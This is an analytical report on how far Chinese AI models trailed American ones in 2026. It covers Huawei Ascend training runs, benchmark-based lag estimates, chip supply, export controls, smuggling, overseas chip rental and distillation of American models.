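Huawei researchers have reported the most complete training runs on Ascend. *Pangu Ultra* (April 2025) describes a model with 135 billion parameters. To keep training stable, the researchers changed how the model initializes its parameters and rescales its internal signals. In their own tests, it beat the largest dense models (those that use every parameter for every token) from Mistral and Meta's Llama family on almost all major language tasks.

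A month later, *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reported a larger model, with 718 billion parameters, that performed about as well as R1. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips and achieved 30% utilization, the share of the chips' theoretical arithmetic speed that goes into calculations the model needs. V3's published figures imply slightly higher utilization for DeepSeek's H800s, about 34% of their 16-bit speed.

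Huawei needed more chips than DeepSeek. If its 6,000 chips were 910Bs, each with half the arithmetic speed of a 910C, they could have done DeepSeek-V3's training in about 56 days at 30% utilization. DeepSeek took about the same time with a third as many chips.

DeepSeek had a much worse experience with Ascend. After R1 came out, Chinese authorities encouraged the company to switch to Huawei's chips, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model* adds that the company went back to Nvidia chips for training and planned to use Ascend for inference.

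In March 2025, industry sources told CSIS that DeepSeek had tested Huawei's software and expected it to take years to become a viable alternative. CSIS also cited a 2024 report in which Huawei employees called the software "difficult and unstable to use."

Before training Pangu Ultra MoE, Huawei's researchers ran simulations to find a model design that suited Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek, which had developed its earlier models on Nvidia chips, probably lacked this advantage.

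*SLAI T-Rex* suggests how much this can matter. The team started with a public recipe for training V4-Pro on Ascend and got only 11.67% utilization. The chips spent 52% of their working time exchanging data. About a quarter of the rest went to sparse attention, the part of V4 that picks out which passages of a long text to read closely. During this work, the chips' vector units were busy less than 10% of the time because they were waiting for small, scattered pieces of data. By contrast, the units that do ordinary matrix multiplication were busy more than 90% of the time during that operation.

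The team raised utilization to 34.22% by dividing the work differently among the chips and rewriting the slowest pieces of code. It partly automated the rewriting with an AI agent.

This was post-training, which adjusts an existing model. In pre-training, the first and usually much longer stage, a model learns from trillions of tokens. The team gave V4-Pro extra material on operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and allocating resources, and its average score on tests in that field rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* cites the Shenzhen government's statement that the cluster had at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs.

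At the same utilization, 1,000 of these chips would need about 14 months to pre-train V4-Pro from scratch. Ten thousand would need about six weeks, if the larger group ran as efficiently. Common estimates are that Huawei made several hundred thousand 910Cs in 2025 alone, so unreliable hardware and immature software were probably bigger obstacles to pre-training than the number of chips.

Reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, is hard to classify as either training or inference because it consists mostly of generating text. A company could have the model generate practice answers on Ascend chips, then use Nvidia chips to adjust the model's parameters to favor the better answers. DeepSeek's tests on the two platforms included this kind of text generation. Huawei's statement about V4-Flash could therefore refer to anything from generating practice answers to a large share of pre-training.

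### How researchers measure the lag

To express a difference in ability as a number of months, researchers first need to put models on a common scale. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method from educational testing. It assumes that the probability that model *i* solves task *j* depends only on the model's ability, θᵢ, and the task's difficulty, δⱼ:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

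CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results of many models on many tasks. Epoch AI's index is similar but also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones.

For each day since 2023, Epoch AI calculated how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The newest models in the analysis date from December 2025.

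CAISI (2026) found that V4-Pro lagged by about eight months, which put it at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields, all chosen before it saw the results. The newer GPT-5.5 was far ahead. CAISI's scores imply that on a typical task that GPT-5.5 would solve half the time, V4-Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

DeepSeek had been more optimistic, estimating in its paper that V4-Pro trailed the best models by three to six months. CAISI calculated that the lag would be only about two months if measured on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. The estimate depends on the choice of benchmarks because V4-Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on some tests and fell far behind on others.

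| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private version | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench, not public | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32%, estimated from some of the tasks |

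V4-Pro did worst on hacking and on the two tests whose questions are not public. Developers can tune a model for well-known tests, deliberately or not, and questions sometimes leak into training data. But the tests V4-Pro did worst on were also harder and left more room for the models' scores to differ, so the results do not prove that DeepSeek tuned V4 for public benchmarks.

Some of the difference between CAISI's eight-month estimate and lower ones comes from how researchers count. In its comparison with GPT-5, CAISI counts from the day OpenAI released that model. Epoch AI's method would count from the last day on which no American model was clearly better than GPT-5. On Epoch's index, that day came in November 2025, just before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. A Chinese model that equaled GPT-5 in late April 2026 would therefore be more than eight months behind by CAISI's method and about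 five by Epoch's. CAISI also compared the long-term trends of the two countries' best models and again found a gap of about eight months.

### Why Kimi K3 seemed to catch up

American officials and AI executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The article appeared the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of building web pages.

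The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, measured K3's lag on two indexes. K3 was about 1.5 months behind on the index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's, where its score was preliminary. The model and the date were the same, so nearly all of the difference comes from the benchmarks. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of coding problems and tasks for AI agents, which are K3's strengths. On difficult mathematics, K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

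Moonshot's choice of benchmarks also favored K3. Of the 35 it published results on, 24 were about images or agents, and none tested cybersecurity or very long texts. Even so, K3 scored below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on most of the 35.

K3 did much worse on hacking. It scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The result is preliminary. CAISI based its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on one benchmark of 41 tasks, all about exploiting software flaws, while other models took more varied tests.

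The UK's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap in a broader study of other Chinese models, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. The institute used 70 narrow cybersecurity tests to compare GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro with earlier American models. The Chinese models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to 10 months for their predecessors through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated multi-step attacks. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months.

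### Open-weight, Chinese and unreleased models

The British figure and Epoch's October figure are for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are not, so comparing open-weight with closed models usually gives a similar result to comparing Chinese with American ones. The results can differ when the best Chinese model is closed, as some of Alibaba's have been, or when the best open-weight model is not Chinese.

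Epoch AI calculated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla gave the same figure for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

In early December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis scores to estimate that K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gave a figure of 93 days, probably from the same calculation, and reported that K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. American models were improving so fast that a three-month lag meant a large difference in ability.

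| Date | Source | Comparison | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | General index | 7 months on average |
| May 2026 | CAISI | V4-Pro and American models | Nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | General index | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models | Artificial Analysis index | About 1.5 months |
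| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models | Epoch AI's index, preliminary score | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro with closed models | 70 cybersecurity tests | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | K3.1 Pro and public closed models | Artificial Analysis scores | About 3 months |

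The best-supported range for the gap in general ability in 2026 is roughly three to eight months. The outlier is K3's 1.5 months, which comes from an index that gives extra weight to what K3 does best. Some evidence suggests the gap has narrowed since 2024, but the studies use different tests and ways of counting, so the table doesn't reliably show a trend.

All of these figures depend on release dates, and American companies sometimes use a model internally long before the public can. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If American companies generally held models back six weeks longer than Chinese companies, the true lag would be six weeks longer than the measured one, but outsiders do not know how the delays actually compare.

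The lag is usually measured by how long ago American models were at the Chinese level, so a stronger unreleased American model does not change it. Such a model does widen the capability gap that the Chinese developer has to close. K3 appeared 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and was still about five points below it on Epoch AI's scale, according to scaling01's estimates.

### Forecasts based on chip supply

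CSIS based its March 2025 forecast of the gap between American and Chinese models partly on chips, whereas many others have extended benchmark trends. It expected Huawei to have millions of AI chips within a year or two, though much weaker than Nvidia's. From this, and from China's record of smuggling, government investment and real innovation, it concluded that an American lead of more than a year or two was unrealistic "even with extremely aggressive export controls."

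CSIS's forecast about the gap has held comfortably so far, as no estimate for 2026 is above about eight months. But the gap had averaged about seven months before the forecast, so predicting no change would have done at least as well. The forecast about chips was also right, if Epoch AI's production estimates are close.

CSIS was more specific about how China might use its chips. It thought it plausible, perhaps likely, that DeepSeek would train models on Nvidia chips and run them on a much larger number of Ascends. DeepSeek reportedly chose this approach for R2 a few months later, and most of what is known about V4 is consistent with it. The forecast therefore looks accurate about how the chips would be used as well as about the size of the gap, although nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much of V4's training ran on each company's chips.

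CSIS also expected the controls to hurt China most over the next few rounds of growth in computing power, as American companies trained and ran models with ten, a hundred and then a thousand times as much. This has not come true yet, as public Chinese models' lag behind American ones had not grown by December 2026. But CSIS gave no date, and part of the effect it expected was on how many copies of a model China could run, which no benchmark measures.

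## Why a large hardware gap produced a small model gap

Huawei produced about one twenty-sixth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, yet the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by only about three to eight months. This is partly because AI resources and methods improve so fast that even a large disadvantage in computing power amounts to a fairly short delay. Chinese developers also had far more chips than Huawei could supply, and they learned from American research and American models' answers.

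### Turning a computing gap into months

Effective compute is the number of operations that go into training a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new method gets the same result with half the operations, effective compute doubles. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year and a follower always has 1/r as much. The follower reaches the leader's present level once growth has made up the factor r:

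lag in years = ln r / ln g

In early 2025 CSIS quoted Epoch AI's estimates that computing resources were growing 4.6 times a year and algorithms were improving 3 times a year. Multiplying the two rates gives g = 13.8. A tenfold disadvantage then means a lag of ln 10 / ln 13.8 = 0.88 years (about 10.5 months), and a 25-fold disadvantage means a lag of 1.23 years (about 15 months).

| Leader's advantage (r) | Lag in months if g = 4.6 | If g = 13.8 | If g = 27.6 |
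|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 5 times | 13 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| 10 times | 18 | 10.5 | 8.3 |
| 25 times | 25 | 15 | 12 |
| 100 times | 36 | 21 | 17 |

The 4.6 column shows the lag if algorithms stopped improving. The 27.6 column doubles the growth rate, because estimates from early 2025 may be out of date. Doubling it shortens each lag by only about a fifth. A hundredfold disadvantage produces only twice the lag of a tenfold one.

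The hardest number to estimate is r. It should compare the computing power that Chinese and American developers put into their best models, and a year's chip output is a poor substitute. Nvidia sells to companies worldwide, many of which never train a large model, and AI developers use many of their chips to serve customers. Chinese developers still use chips from earlier years.

A single training run needs a tiny share of the computing power that a country's annual chip output can supply. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 trillion trillion operations. About 900 H100s could do that in a year at the utilization DeepSeek achieved with V3. Huawei's 2026 chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, so V4-Pro's final run needed roughly a thousandth of what they could do in a year. A country can therefore be far behind in total computing power and still have enough for several runs near the frontier,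 if someone gathers the chips in one place and gets them to work together.

The formula also assumes that both sides have the same algorithms at the same time, that growth is steady, and that a model's ability depends only on effective compute. Under these assumptions, we can use it to estimate r from the lag, and a lag of three to eight months gives an r of about 2 to 6. Chinese developers were therefore performing as if they had between a sixth and half of the Americans' effective compute, much more than you would expect from Huawei's share of chip output.

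### How Chinese developers got American chips

Some of the hardware was already in China when the controls began. According to a Financial Times report cited by CSIS, High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had acquired more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022, when they were the most advanced AI chips in the world. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had that many.

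Nvidia next sold China the slowed A800 and H800. Former officials told CSIS that the Biden administration had realized by December 2022 that these chips would defeat the purpose of its new rule, but the administration didn't ban them until October 2023. While these chips were legal, Chinese buyers had little reason to smuggle on a large scale, because they were nearly as good as the banned ones. After the ban, Nvidia sold the weaker H20.

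SemiAnalysis's estimate of the chips available to DeepSeek and its parent in early 2025 includes all of these.

| Chip | Estimated number | When Chinese companies could buy it without a special license |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never |

The estimate relies on anonymous industry sources. If it is right, DeepSeek could have obtained five-sixths of its chips legally, and smuggling would account for at most the 10,000 H100s. That is still about five times the number of chips in the cluster that trained V3.

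Smuggling and overseas rental may have mattered more for newer chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which are banned from export to China. The article does not describe the signs, so it is weak evidence for a sweeping claim. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer it cites, thought the training might have happened in data centers outside China.

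The rental business was large. According to Technopolis News, the investment bank Jefferies predicted that the November 2026 rule on remote access could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-center revenue the following year. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 for a B300, even the lower figure would buy more than a million chips, with several times the computing power of all the Ascend chips Huawei made in 2026. Some of that revenue is for networking equipment, and not every affected data center serves mainly Chinese customers, but even a third of it would buy more computing power than Huawei produced that year.

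Individual deals were much smaller. Moonshot canceled a $150 million contract to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). A company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a site in Johor, Malaysia, according to a New York Times report cited in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

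### What became of the H200 licenses

The H200 could have added a lot of computing power inside China. Under the licensing policy of January 2026, Washington approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed his staff at the Commerce Department to approve sales faster. But in July, Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) described deliveries as negligible.

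By then Beijing was the main obstacle. It allowed the first deliveries in August but required most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, to stay outside the mainland, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 chips each, while some 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted by Technopolis News, said Beijing would rather create demand for China's own chip industry.

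On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to ship more. She did not explain why. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter ending October 25.

That revenue is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in storage. *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025) puts the low end of the price range for leading AI chips at $25,000, and at that price the stored chips would cost $15 billion. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in other quarters or not recorded them yet, or the reported number of chips may be too high. If the number is right, the chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's entire 2026 output.

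The H200 licenses probably did very little to keep the model gap small. DeepSeek released V4 in April and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, both before the first large buyers received their chips.

Nobody has published a full count of the American chips that Chinese developers use, but IDC's market data allow a rough estimate of their effect. Huawei supplied about a quarter of the AI accelerator cards sold in China in 2025. If Chinese developers had four times as much computing power as Huawei supplied, r would fall from 26 to 6.5 and the predicted lag from 15 months to about nine. This estimate assumes all cards are equally fast and leaves out chips rented abroad. Even so, it brings the predicted lag close to the top of the measured range without assuming any special skill or copying by Chinese developers.

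### Cheaper methods, borrowed and invented

A follower needs less computing power to reach a given level because methods have improved since the leader got there. If methods become 3 times as efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's rate, a developer that arrives eight months later needs about half as many operations. The follower gets this full benefit only if the improvements spread quickly. If Chinese developers received every new algorithm six months late, their effective compute would be lower by a factor of 1.7, which would add about two and a half months to the lag.

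Chinese developers have also invented new methods. CSIS reported that researchers at American universities had reproduced some of DeepSeek's results, and that American companies were adapting its techniques for their own models. Some of these techniques were new, while American developers had already discovered others and kept them secret. CSIS thought DeepSeek's background in high-speed trading helped, since such firms work obsessively to get the most out of their computers.

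Comparing V4-Pro with GPT-5 gives a rough idea of how large these savings were. CAISI judged V4-Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 66 trillion trillion operations to train, nearly seven times as many as V4-Pro. Ordinary progress in algorithms would explain a factor of about 2.1 over eight months, which leaves a factor of about 3.3 for DeepSeek's own ideas, copying, and errors in the estimates. Errors could account for all of that remainder. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, and if the true number were 20 trillion trillion, ordinary progress in algorithms would explain the whole difference.

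CSIS saw DeepSeek's efficiency gains as part of a trend that American developers had driven for years. It thought the gains were surprising because they came from China, not because they were unusually large. Some of them only made up for worse hardware. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results, which Allen took as a reference to training on H800s instead of H100s. By the formula, that handicap equals about three to six months.

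DeepSeek's efficiency is easy to exaggerate because its best-known cost figure covers only the final training run of V3. The company's paper implied that this run cost $5.6 million, at $2 per chip-hour. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

### How much distillation helped

Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions or tasks, keeps the best answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Its model then doesn't have to find good solutions by trial and error, which would take a lot of computing power. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

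Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents on distillation for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, producing 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

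Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models. An official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

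Anthropic's counts show that distillation is widespread, but they are weaker evidence of its effect. In September 2026 the company disclosed nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. It attributed about 23 million of them to Moonshot and 3.4 million to Z.ai, according to Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models*. If the total covers only those three companies, Alibaba accounts for more than 170 million. Yet Moonshot has had the strongest Chinese model since July. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor guide to how much a developer gained, and a few well-chosen answers may help more than many ordinary ones.

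The evidence that particular models relied on distillation is mixed. After American officials accused Moonshot of distillation in July, several researchers said they had seen no proof and pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations, as Shen reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot also credited its own changes to the model's design. In October, a Reuters story published in Deccan Chronicle as *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) said that K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash had benefited from distilling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both claims could be true, since they are about different models.

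The most useful estimate is an internal one from DeepSeek. According to The News International, its researchers calculated in October that their lag, then three to six months, could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation. This account is secondhand, but DeepSeek had no obvious reason to exaggerate its dependence on American models in an internal document.

If DeepSeek is right, distillation shortens the lag by three to six months, equivalent to a factor of about 2 to 4 in effective compute. The formula gives a lag of 15 months for a country that relied on Huawei's chips and had no other help. Distillation would then explain a third to a half of the difference between that prediction and DeepSeek's actual lag. This rough calculation suggests that distillation was important but not the main reason for the small gap.

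Distillation also weakens the link between chips and model lag that the formula assumes. A distilled model's progress depends partly on how good the model it learns from is, so a developer that can query the newest American models will stay fairly close to them even as its disadvantage in chips grows. But the developer has to wait until those models are available, so distillation is more useful for keeping up than for taking the lead.

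### Where the shortage of chips did matter

Chinese executives have complained about chips for years. In July 2024 Liang said DeepSeek's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, called limited computing resources the most severe problem and expected tighter American controls to widen the gap in AI adoption in the short term. Allen quotes both men as evidence that the controls had an effect. Executives might exaggerate a shortage to win support from Beijing, but admitting one also risks discouraging customers and investors.

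A chip shortage probably limits experiments before it limits final training runs. V3's final run would have taken only 56 hours on the 50,000 newer Nvidia chips that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek and its parent. The company needed the rest of its chip time for testing ideas, running failed versions and serving users. A developer with fewer chips can still complete one large run, but it has to choose its ideas more carefully beforehand and test fewer of them at full size. Benchmarks cover only the models it builds, so they don't measure what it loses by testing fewer ideas.

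The shortage also limits how many people can use a model. Alibaba said in November 2026 that its cloud business would grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*. Tencent said the same month that its next model would be late. These statements are more persuasive than an anonymous report because both companies had to give investors bad news about themselves.

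Allen cited an estimate that five American companies would invest more than $450 billion in AI in 2026, while Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips that year. These figures overstate the ratio between the two countries because the first includes buildings and power and the second covers only one Chinese supplier. The difference in scale is still large, but most of the American money pays for capacity that a comparison of the two countries' best models cannot measure.

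Later in November, developers of the strongest Chinese models were also reportedly slowing down. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month, but people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it might not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad.

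Longer intervals between releases would increase the lag even if each new model were no further behind at release. Suppose a company's model is three months behind when it comes out. Just before the next release, the company will be nine months behind if the interval is six months, and 15 months behind if it is a year. The national lag would grow less, because other Chinese companies would release models in the meantime.

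### Does the small gap show that the controls failed?

After DeepSeek released R1, many commentators in both countries argued that the export controls had failed and that a leading AI developer did not need huge numbers of advanced chips. CSIS saw some merit in the first claim but rejected the second. DeepSeek had used chips that the flawed 2022 rule allowed Nvidia to sell, so its success showed the effect of a large gap in the controls. Critics can answer that the controls worked this way in practice, and that smugglers and rental companies found new gaps when Washington closed the old ones.

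Defenders of the controls compare the present with what would have happened without them. Allen told a Senate committee that the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China if the United States had not blocked exports. He also wrote the CSIS report on DeepSeek, so his testimony and that report should not count as independent support for this view.

The lag formula supports defenders of the controls in one respect. Even very effective controls would produce a lag of months, so a gap of that size does not prove that the controls did little, as critics often claim. If the controls reduced Chinese developers' effective compute to a third of what it would have been, they added five months to the lag and could account for most of the measured gap. The same arithmetic should lower expectations of what controls can achieve. A tenfold cut in computing power adds less than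 a year, so any judgment of the controls depends heavily on how valuable one thinks that delay is.

Without the controls, Chinese models could plausibly be level with American ones, but there is less reason to think they would be ahead. To get ahead by computing power alone, Chinese companies would have had to outspend American companies that were investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while competing with them for TSMC's limited supply of chips. They would also have had less reason to develop some of their most efficient methods, such as V3's workarounds for the H800's slow links. American companies have since been able to copy these methods.

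The claim that the effect of the controls will grow with scale assumes that the ratio of American to Chinese computing power will also grow. In the formula, a constant ratio produces a constant lag, however large the computers become. If American computing power grew 4.6 times a year and Chinese computing power only doubled, for example, the lag would increase by nearly four months each year. Epoch AI's projection that Huawei's output of computing power will fall to about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028 would imply a lag of 21 months, but only for developers that had no other chips and did not use distillation.

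The formula leaves out another way scale could matter. If AI models do more of the AI research, a developer with fewer chips can run fewer copies of its models, so it will test fewer ideas and improve its algorithms more slowly. A chip shortage would then reduce both parts of effective compute. Public measurements of the lag had not shown this effect by December 2026.

### What 2026 adds

The best evidence would be a record of the chips each Chinese developer used, including rented ones, and the capabilities of its models. The case for the controls would be much stronger if developers with more computing power consistently lagged less, after allowing for distillation. Neither the developers nor their suppliers have published such a record.

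Another way to explain the small model gap is to consider how it would change if China lost one source of help at a time. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates homegrown capabilities, which come from China's own chips, talent and data, from those derived from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips and help from American models. Two countries with the same lag today could respond very differently to losing that outside help.

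In November 2026 Chinese developers began to lose several kinds of help. Nvidia announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping H200s, and the rule on remote access took effect two days later. On November 20 OpenAI reported that in an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier conversations succeeded 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 54% for GPT-6 Astra. The test covered only one technique, and developers have others. One of Reuters' sources said Moonshot had already switched to distilling models from Google and Meta.

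DeepSeek estimates that the lag would be nine months without distillation. The formula gives about 15 months for developers that have only Huawei's chips but use the same methods as the Americans. If the measured lag is still below eight months at the end of 2027, after a year of well-enforced restrictions, it will be hard to argue that Chinese developers depended heavily on American chips and models. A lag of more than a year would support the defenders of the controls.

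If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, the timing will make it difficult to tell how much is due to the loss of chips and how much to the loss of distillation. Comparing companies could help, because Moonshot relies on rented computing power and is looking for suppliers in Europe, while some larger companies own many chips inside China. The remote-access rule is the likelier cause if Moonshot slows down much more than those companies, and the loss of distillation is likelier if they all slow down by about the same amount.

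Beijing's decisions also complicate the comparison. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong already had American approval, so at least part of the shortage in late 2026 was China's own choice. Attributing the whole lag to export controls would count the effects of Chinese import policy as an American success. But Beijing may have been willing to refuse the chips partly because earlier controls had convinced it that foreign supply was unreliable.

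The delays in November are only early evidence. GLM-5.5 was already late when the remote-access rule took effect, and one of Reuters' sources partly blamed better defenses against distillation. Moonshot's longer schedule was a forecast of what would happen if it lost all its foreign computing power. Data centers already serving Chinese customers had 90 days to obtain authorization, so some of that computing power could remain available until mid-February 2027.
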